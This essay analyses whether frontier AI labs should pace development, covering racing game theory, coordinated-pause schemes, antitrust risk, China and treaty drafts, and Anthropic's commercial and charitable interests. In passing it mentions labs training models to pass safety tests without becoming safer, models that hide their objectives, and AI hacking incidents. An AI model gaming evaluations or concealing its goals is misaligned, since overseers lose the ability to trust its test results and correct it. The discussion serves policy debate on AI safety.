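Now suppose both labs think that AI built in a hurry could easily kill the winner too. Racing while the other lab slows down is then worth 2 instead of 4.

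| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. A still races if it expects B to race, but prefers to slow if it is sure B will. If p is the chance that B slows, A gets 3p on average by slowing and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so it slows when p is above 50%. With more labs, it is harder for A to be confident that the others will all slow. If A has four rivals, each 80% likely to slow independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 41%.

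In the assurance game, verification solves most of the problem, because neither lab wants to cheat once it knows that the other has slowed. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can win by racing once it knows that B has slowed, so the labs also need a penalty for cheating. A fine worth more than 1 point would make cheating worth less than the 3 points A gets by slowing. If inspectors caught only half the cheats, the fine would have to be worth more than 2 points.

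The threat to start racing again can also deter cheating. Suppose the labs in the prisoner's dilemma choose again every quarter for a year, and a lab that discovers cheating races from then on. Two honest labs get 12 points each. A lab that cheats from the start gets 7 if its rival finds out after one quarter, but 13 if it can hide the cheating for three. A lab that cheats only in the last quarter also gets 13, so a pause with a fixed end date gives every lab a reason to restart early. The threat is useless if one quarter's lead settles the race. That could happen if Toby Ord is right about how far ahead recursive self-improvement could put the first lab to reach it.

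A lab that slows alone risks defeat, which is the worst result in both tables. Axios called the labs' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because of this risk, but the risk doesn't distinguish the two games. They differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that its rivals had slowed. Anthropic's conditional promise to stop implies that it is playing the assurance game. Altman's remark in July that pacing is "in everyone's interest" implies the same about OpenAI, but a lab that meant to cheat would also say these things.

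Another difficulty Felstead mentions is that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors. A lab that trusts itself to build AI safely doesn't think its own victory would be dangerous, so it values winning at closer to 4 than to 2. Anthropic's founding argument, that a careful company should be at the front, therefore makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Even one lab that trusts itself this way is enough to undermine the assurance game, because its rival can't expect it to slow down.

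### The case for going first

If A slows first in the assurance game and B can see that it has, B gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, so it slows too, even without a treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 4 by racing, so it races, and A loses its lead without slowing B down. A lab that slows first therefore risks losing its lead if it has misjudged what its rivals want.

The best argument for a unilateral pause is that it could change what others want. Companies rarely withdraw their most profitable products unless a regulator, a court or a scandal forces them to, so a lab worth more than a trillion dollars would be much harder to dismiss if it stopped training new models than if it published another essay. People who regard talk of danger as marketing would have to explain why the company was destroying so much of its value. Politicians who had treated the risk as speculative might hold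 hearings, and employees at other labs would ask why their own managers had not paused too.

The lab would have to show what danger it had found. OpenAI's board gave only a vague reason for dismissing Altman in 2023, and he was back within five days. A convincing pause would come with test results, an account of the fixes that had failed, and confirmation from outsiders such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute. If the problem was likely to affect other companies' models, the evidence would give their leaders a selfish reason to stop. But some of the evidence might also help a reckless developer build the dangerous system.

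The usual reply is that a lab that slowed down alone would lose its influence. Without new models, its revenue would fall, leaving less money for safety research. Researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would leave for competitors. Governments might express concern but not act. If the danger turned out to be smaller than the lab had thought, people would take the next warning less seriously.

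There is little evidence either way. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in August, Anthropic didn't announce a matching halt. But OpenAI was responding to its own security failure, so this wasn't a real test of what a full pause with published evidence would do.

The argument about influence is strong against an indefinite pause but much weaker against a short one. A lab that stops for less time than its lead will still be ahead when it restarts, and it will still have most of its customers and staff. Anthropic can fairly say that it shouldn't stop for years while others continue, but that doesn't excuse a leading lab from stopping for a month or two if it has found something alarming.

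### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one lab's discovery would stop the others as well. Both worked at GovAI. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A lab tests its frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. If the model fails, the lab stops training and releasing that model and any similar ones.
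3. The other labs learn of the result and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The lab contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test it failed.

During the pause, the labs would also publish no related research and restrict access to similar models they had already released. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who can enforce it.

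| Version | Who tests the models | How other labs find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Labs or outside testers | The lab publishes the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each lab |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The lab tells them | The other labs, through penalties in a contract | The labs together |
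| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing could work in an assurance game, where labs mainly need to know what the others are doing. A contract adds the penalty that a prisoner's dilemma requires, but a rich lab could break the contract and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest tying penalties to revenue and making them large enough to hurt. They also suggest that cloud providers could refuse computing power to a lab that ignored a pause, though that wouldn't stop a lab with its own chips.

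They considered the mutual auditor the best compromise between what was desirable and what labs might accept, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They ranked voluntary pausing last. That option is the closest to what happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart.

Alaga and Schuett don't specify the hardest part of the scheme, which is how dangerous a model must be to fail and how similar another lab's model must be before that lab has to stop too. When OpenAI became worried about Astra's hacking skills in August, a strict reading of the scheme would have required Anthropic and Google DeepMind to stop work on comparable models, but each could have argued that its own were different.

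Labs could also abuse the scheme. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. If labs use different auditors, a lab that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up. Open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make both kinds of abuse harder. A lab might also train its models to pass the tests without making them safer, so the auditor would need to keep some tests secret.

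### Why antitrust law matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so it has little to fear from this law. Companies that promise one another to slow down might be breaking it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause as such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

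Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. A court might treat AI differently if it believed a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers can't count on that, and a company that loses must pay three times the damage it caused.

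The measures that would make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need firm commitments, inspections and penalties, but Felstead points out that each helps to prove that an agreement exists. Alaga and Schuett hoped that an independent auditor would reduce the problem. Felstead thinks separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky, because a failed test at one company would stop production at another. The cleanest solution would be an act of Congress requiring companies to stop, because a company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it probably doesn't offer the same protection.

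Amodei raised the antitrust problem in September. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the government didn't have to take part in talks between labs but would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work to give people confidence in its safety. Both may be right, because OpenAI can admit evaluators or delay a model on its own, but a promise to go only as fast as Anthropic might need a waiver.

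Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

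The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they also cite the employees' July statement. They don't claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down alone or ask Congress for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies control its safety.

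The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether the companies agreed to slow down. Altman and Musk praised an essay, but nobody has published terms that state how much each company would slow down, or for how long. The plaintiffs' better evidence is a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Whether that helps them depends on what the companies discussed, since sharing a method for testing models is not the same as agreeing to limit how fast they develop them.

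The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, a careful company would have a reason not to ask for permission. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, wrote in an update on 3 October that no court had certified the class, so other subscribers had nothing to claim.

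By June the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports that several respondents wanted to protect joint safety work by AI labs. He wants new guidance to explain when a safety pause would fall under the rule of reason, but he opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to cover ordinary collusion. Guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or stop subscribers from suing.

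### China and an international agreement

Even a legal American slowdown would not bind Chinese companies. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that this concern was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese companies to have less interest in frontier models for fear of the Communist Party's reaction. The point about short pauses still holds, but the expectation about Chinese companies was wrong, as GLM-5.3's hacking skills show.

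Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If safety research removes 30% of the remaining risk each year, six months of research would remove only about 16%. This is why the AI Futures Project, which expects the safety work to take many years, thinks that reducing risk to a very low level requires an international deal.

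Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to coordinate with China where possible. These policies can support each other, since a longer American lead gives American companies more time to slow down safely and gives China a reason to negotiate. But Chinese leaders may well suspect that a country denying them chips is proposing a slowdown to keep them behind. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training, but that would supply China with the chips it would need to break the deal.

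Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that would go much further than pacing. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's June framework would start to apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply well beyond the frontier labs.

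The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with the permitted computing power. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The coalition would first respond to countries that broke the rules with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt their projects by other means.

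The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead and useful AI, and that governments could misuse the monitoring. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to it. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Their case depends on a very pessimistic view of alignment. Someone who thinks researchers need two more years, as Amodei apparently does, would have little reason to accept such a drastic treaty.

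Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to Amodei's international plan for another reason. In June, Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their rules, keep chips from adversaries and share them with trusted partners. He hoped the whole world would eventually take part. Ryan argues that a closed group can't inspect the places it most needs to see, and that countries outside it have little reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences, so an engineered disease or a large cyberattack could hurt them badly. Amodei mentions these countries only once in his essay, as possible recipients of AI's benefits.

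Ryan prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, a system designed for rivals as well as allies. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification and the most exposed countries to help set the standards. He acknowledges that inspections can be very hard to negotiate. After a decade of work, talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this difficulty as a reason to start early, but AI companies may move too fast for another decade of talks.

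The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would include China, America's main rival, but give most countries little say. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, which would stay small so it could change the rules quickly. A small council is reasonable if dangerous AI is only a few years away, because those two countries have most of the frontier developers. It becomes harder to defend as chips spread, because inspectors would then need permission to enter data centres in countries that had no vote on the rules.

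## Whether slowing down serves Anthropic's commercial interest

The companies that would have to slow down are also helping to write the rules. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry or its leading firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Captured rules can still be strict, because an established company may welcome an expensive safety requirement if it can afford it and a new competitor can't.

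In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules often win support. Many places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they made money when the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers benefited without the two groups ever needing to meet.

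In the AI version, worried researchers are usually the Baptists and the leading labs are the bootleggers. Anthropic's leaders may be both, because they give moral reasons for slowing down and might also profit from it.

A position can be sincere, self-serving and correct at once. A doctor who owns shares in a vaccine company may honestly recommend a vaccine that works. To judge her sincerity, a patient could ask whether she recommended it before she bought the shares, or when doing so cost her money. To judge whether the advice serves her interests, the patient could work out what she earns if people follow it. The patient would still need trial results to know whether the vaccine works.

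### The charge against Anthropic

The argument that a slowdown would benefit Anthropic has four premises:

1. Anthropic leads the field.
2. It already follows many of the rules it proposes, so they would burden other companies more.
3. A slowdown would lock in its lead.
4. Warnings about dangerous AI advertise how powerful its products are, which helped it to sell shares.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, made the charge bluntly within a day of Amodei's September essay. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told both companies to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier. He objected to what they wanted in return, saying they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and stop demanding an approval process that would replace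 product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products.

In a newsletter titled *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes Amodei's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic." He thinks Amodei means what he says, but expects the proposals to change if they ever get in the company's way. He cites Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and thinks the commission could do much more to enforce the law and hold AI companies liable for harm. Karpf adds that companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay whenever their products hacked a website, but he doesn't expect them to ask for harsh penalties.

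Sacks and Khan come from opposite political camps, but both would rather make companies pay for harm than have the industry help design a new system. Making companies pay would probably work well for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it would work badly for a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover one. A company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and nobody could collect compensation after human extinction.

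The premise that Anthropic leads is mostly true, though its lead isn't secure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by "only" 45% in three months.

The premise about burdens is true of any rule with a fixed cost. If audits, reports and lawyers cost each company $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue.

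Whether a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead depends on its design. If a rival is four months behind and every lab halves its speed, the rival needs eight months to reach Anthropic's current level, so Anthropic has twice as long to sell the best product. But if every lab must stop at a set level of capability, the rival catches up four months after Anthropic reaches that level.

### What each proposal would cost

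The table compares the likely effects of the main measures that Anthropic or Amodei has supported.

| Proposal | Anthropic | Rival frontier labs | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators | Small extra cost, because it has already started | Larger cost for labs that have done less | No cost until they pass the size thresholds |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before new models do AI research | High cost, because Claude writes most of its code | High for OpenAI, lower for labs that use AI less | No cost at first, and a chance to catch up |
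| Government power to block unsafe models | High cost, because the leader tends to reach each danger level first | Similar cost, but later | Little cost until they near the frontier |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | Less legal risk | Less legal risk | Possible harm from agreements they didn't join |
| Tighter controls on chips for China | Gain, because Chinese rivals get fewer chips | Gain for American labs, large loss for Chinese ones | The same split by country |
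| State laws and liability left in place | More rules and lawsuits | More rules and lawsuits | The same, with less money for lawyers |

Karpf's claim fits the audits, the waiver and the chip controls, but not the waiting period or the power to block models, both of which could cost the leading company the most. The claim was closer to the truth when Karpf made it in September, because Amodei didn't publish the waiting period until November.

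Even an expensive rule might help Anthropic if it bound every company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. A company whose rivals might achieve it first has a commercial reason to want nobody to achieve it. But a company that sincerely feared full recursive self-improvement would want the same rule, so support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of a company's motives, and what the company gives up on its own is better evidence.

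#### Exemptions for smaller developers

Anthropic's June framework exempts developers whose AI revenue and research spending are below its thresholds, whatever the size of their models. A company trying to suppress newcomers would want the rules to cover them. Amodei has also cited California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use a revenue threshold of $500 million, as protecting smaller companies.

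Startups dispute this, according to Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). They say the exemptions don't spare them higher compliance costs. Frazier doesn't explain why, but large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier, and a growing company has to prepare before it reaches the threshold. He thinks policymakers should look at what happens to these companies and rely less on the protections written into a bill. He also warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can concentrate power in established firms, one of the dangers Amodei himself writes about.

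The exemptions may also change. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on capability instead of computing power. That makes sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train, but it could bring smaller developers under the rules if the revenue and spending thresholds fell too. For now, the exemptions are evidence against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture.

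#### State laws and liability

Large companies usually prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws and put no federal law in their place. His November principles also allow stricter state laws and lawsuits, which answers Sacks's complaint about replacing product liability, at least for that plan.

Most companies in Anthropic's place would choose a single national rule. Opposing one may still serve Anthropic's interest, because it can afford lawyers in fifty states and a startup can't. But if supporting and opposing a national rule both count as self-interest, self-interest can't explain the choice between them, so it's more useful to compare Anthropic's position with the one most companies would take.

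Under Amodei's position on liability, companies would pay damages only when they had been careless. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December. Amodei's fault-based rule is cheaper than strict liability for a company that can document its precautions, as Anthropic can.

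### The leaked bill

The best evidence for regulatory capture is the draft federal bill that Politico published in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, with the support of an independent evaluator's assessment.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that the draft might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release than current law does. It seemed to him that business interests had won out over safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft left some safety advocates "viscerally angry".

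*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the draft bill by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, left out some things Anthropic wanted, and took its thresholds for harm from California law. He said Anthropic wanted federal law to override state law only narrowly and would revise that part to make this clearer. He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

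Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He thinks the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He also points out that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. In June Anthropic had proposed a system that would stop labs from choosing their own evaluators. It had also accepted that federal law should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict, and Mowshowitz doesn't think the draft met that standard.

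EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. The draft is therefore poor evidence of his motives, though it is still good evidence of what the company's lobbyists thought Anthropic could accept.

But the draft doesn't support the claim that Anthropic uses regulation against its rivals. A high bar for blocking models would have protected OpenAI, Google and the rest of the frontier industry as much as Anthropic, while possibly harming the public.

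Amodei's November principles were much stricter, but the politics had also changed by then. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress and that their leaders wanted an AI bill. Amodei may have changed his position because of his beliefs, the criticism or the election. He also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Karpf's earlier complaint that he wants them to do so.

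### The warnings and the share sale

Anthropic filed a draft prospectus in early June, the same month it asked for the option to pause. Amodei published his first essay on pacing about six weeks before the public version of the prospectus came out. Karpf concludes that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

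Warnings could plausibly help sell shares. An investor who hears that AI may soon do its own research might also conclude that AI will be very profitable, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the offering price of $83 on the first day of trading. They closed 17% above it. The price doesn't show whether investors bought because of the warnings or despite them.

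The prospectus doesn't fit the advertising theory very well. If frightening people helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasize the danger there, but Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. Nolan reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that hide their objectives, but a company has a legal reason to disclose such risks, since investors can sue if it leaves them out.

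Amodei also held these beliefs before he had shares to sell. He was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic started. The sale may have affected the timing or wording of his warnings, but it can't explain why he believes them.

Karpf has a better point about the money, which Anthropic did not need urgently. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had raised $141 billion before the sale and still had $131 billion. It also had commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so much of the new money will probably pay for chips. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock. That pressure will make the next delay harder. The sale is consistent with Amodei's belief that a careful company should stay at the front, though it would be much harder to explain if he thought everyone should stop.

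He announced the six-week training delay eleven days after the shares began trading. A critic could say that he waited until investors had paid. A supporter could answer that Anthropic did more on its own than investors had reason to expect, since Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out any unilateral pacing beyond the embedded evaluators. Knowing when the company decided on the delay would help in weighing these two views.

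### What Anthropic has given up

In October, Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, they included the computing deals and the leaked bill, as well as complaints that Anthropic designs its own chips, that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and that Anthropic spends heavily on speeding up its own research. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress that attributed Claude's hacking incidents to a "misconfiguration", an explanation Anthropic later walked back.

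Amodei replied that the chips and the research, like the deals, predated the call for pacing. He defended the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He then listed decisions that had cost the company money, and argued that they "far outweigh" the ones Calvin listed. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his examples. The table lists some possible motives.

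| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Possible selfish reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos for several months | Much of its lead | Avoiding blame for cyberattacks |
| Strict biological safeguards | Annoyed customers | Avoiding lawsuits and scandal |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Lost revenue | Approval in Washington |
| Supporting SB 53 | Political risk | It already did much of what the law requires |
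| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Government business and a damaging security label | Loyalty from staff and some customers |

Of Anthropic's actions, its dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest to explain as a commercial strategy. The company refused to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the fight could drive away customers even if it wins. The dispute shows that the company will give up revenue for a principle about surveillance and weapons, but it doesn't show that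 it would do so to slow AI development.

Mowshowitz doesn't think any of these decisions were "nefarious schemes", but he suspects that other considerations sometimes forced Anthropic's decisions in ways the public couldn't see. Amodei hasn't published an estimate of the revenue Anthropic gave up, so people can't really add up the two lists. The company grew very fast despite giving up that revenue.

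On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Employees who own shares would probably lose money if their company stopped training, so these fears are unlikely to be a sales pitch. If the staff are right, continuing to train more capable models is riskier than Anthropic's public products would lead people to think.

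Anthropic's conduct is consistent with its leaders believing in the danger of AI and also wanting to keep the company's position. The company has accepted losses that left it at or near the front of the field, but it dropped its 2023 promise to pause when keeping it could have meant losing that place. Its leaders' concern therefore looks sincere, but there is a limit to what they will give up for it, and outsiders don't know where that limit is.

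### The interests of the other side

Companies that resist restrictions on AI also have money at stake. On 24 July 2026, four days before the employees' statement on pacing, Microsoft organised an open letter in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not.

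Willison sees the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. The letter doesn't directly oppose a slowdown, but a slowdown would be harder to enforce if capable open models were widespread, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them.

Many of the signers would profit from fewer restrictions. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train and run models, and it loses customers in China because of chip controls. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, including to people who run open models. Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so it stands to gain from closed models too.

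Yandle's model fits this coalition better than it fits Anthropic, because the coalition's believers and the people who profit are mostly in different organisations. The Linux Foundation, which also signed, has supported open-source software since long before the AI boom, and it gives the cause some of the moral standing that the Baptists gave to Sunday closing. Nvidia profits by selling the chips.

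Meta's interests are less clear. It has given away many of its models and makes most of its money from advertising, so it depends less than Anthropic on selling access to AI. It is also behind the leading labs, so a rule that slowed every lab equally would keep it behind for longer, but one that restrained only the most capable models would help it catch up. The chief scientist of Meta AI signed the July statement on pacing, which suggests that at least some senior people at Meta aren't thinking only about market share.

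OpenAI supported both July documents, which is consistent because a company can favour open models today and want tools for slowing down later. But neither document required OpenAI to do anything, so its signatures are weak evidence of what it would accept. Sacks comes from venture capital, which invests in the young companies an approval process might burden. He could still be right about cartels despite that interest, and the letter's argument could still be sound despite Nvidia's.

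The signers argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open models let many researchers find and fix flaws. This is partly right, because outsiders can examine open models directly. But criminals can also remove an open model's safeguards, a risk the signers have less reason to emphasise.

The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Three days later, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", though Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States and that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Distillation also lets competitors copy some of Claude's abilities without paying for the research, and free models push down the price Anthropic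 can charge. A crackdown would cost Anthropic almost nothing and protect its main product, so Karpf's suspicion is much better founded here than for the waiting period.

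## The effective altruism movement's financial stake in Anthropic

Charities also gain when Anthropic's share price rises, because the company's founders and many of its employees have promised to give shares away. Some of these donations will probably go to groups connected with effective altruism, including ones that advise governments on how fast AI should advance. Critics doubt that a movement expecting money from Anthropic would ever help to stop the company.

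### How shares become donations

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Amodei described the pledge in a January essay, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The founders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, so they have pledged about 1.35 billion, worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83. But according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled who will get the money or when. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

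The founders would lose little control by giving their shares away. Sataua notes that a founder who keeps just 2% of the shares they held at the offering still helps decide how to vote the founders' special share. The founders could therefore run Anthropic while being the largest donors to groups that judge it.

The employees' scheme is further along. About half the staff take part. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each share a newer employee donates. If a longer-serving employee donates 1,000 shares, charity receives 4,000, worth $332,000 at the offering price. Other shareholders bear the cost, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, which cites figures the company showed to prospective investors.

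TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and Anthropic would add about $53 billion. The average match of 2.3 to 1 implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to employees with the more generous matching rate. These employees joined earlier, when Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were stronger, so they may be more likely than newer staff to give to effective altruist causes.

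Many will give through donor-advised funds. The donor gives shares to a charity that runs the fund, can't take them back, and later recommends where the money should go. The law sets no deadline for spending it. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so most of these shares have no sale price yet.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. At the offering price, the shares were worth about $70 billion. The fund could support charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and nothing ties it to effective altruism.

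The most relevant early investors are Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient Giving. They moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). They have not named the nonprofit. The largest EA-linked stake belonged to FTX, whose bankruptcy managers sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay the exchange's customers and other creditors.

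### How much might reach EA causes?

Nobody knows what share of these gifts will go to causes that effective altruists favour, such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Pollard reports that Amodei and Jared Kaplan first bonded as doctoral students over which charities do the most good. But the Treasury Secretary has said that at least one co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme that would be an unusual choice for an effective altruist.

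The table gives a low and a high case. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund and the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, whose size isn't public.

| | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price at sale | $41.50 | $124.50 | Assumed: 50% below and above the offering price |
| Shares the founders pledged | 1.35 billion | 1.35 billion | 80% of their reported holdings |
| Part of that pledge they carry out | 25% | 100% | Assumed |
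| Employees' pledged shares plus the match | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | TechCrunch's estimate, converted at $95 a share |
| Part of those shares that charities receive | 100% | 100% | Assumed |
| Part of all gifts that goes to EA causes | 10% | 50% | Assumed |
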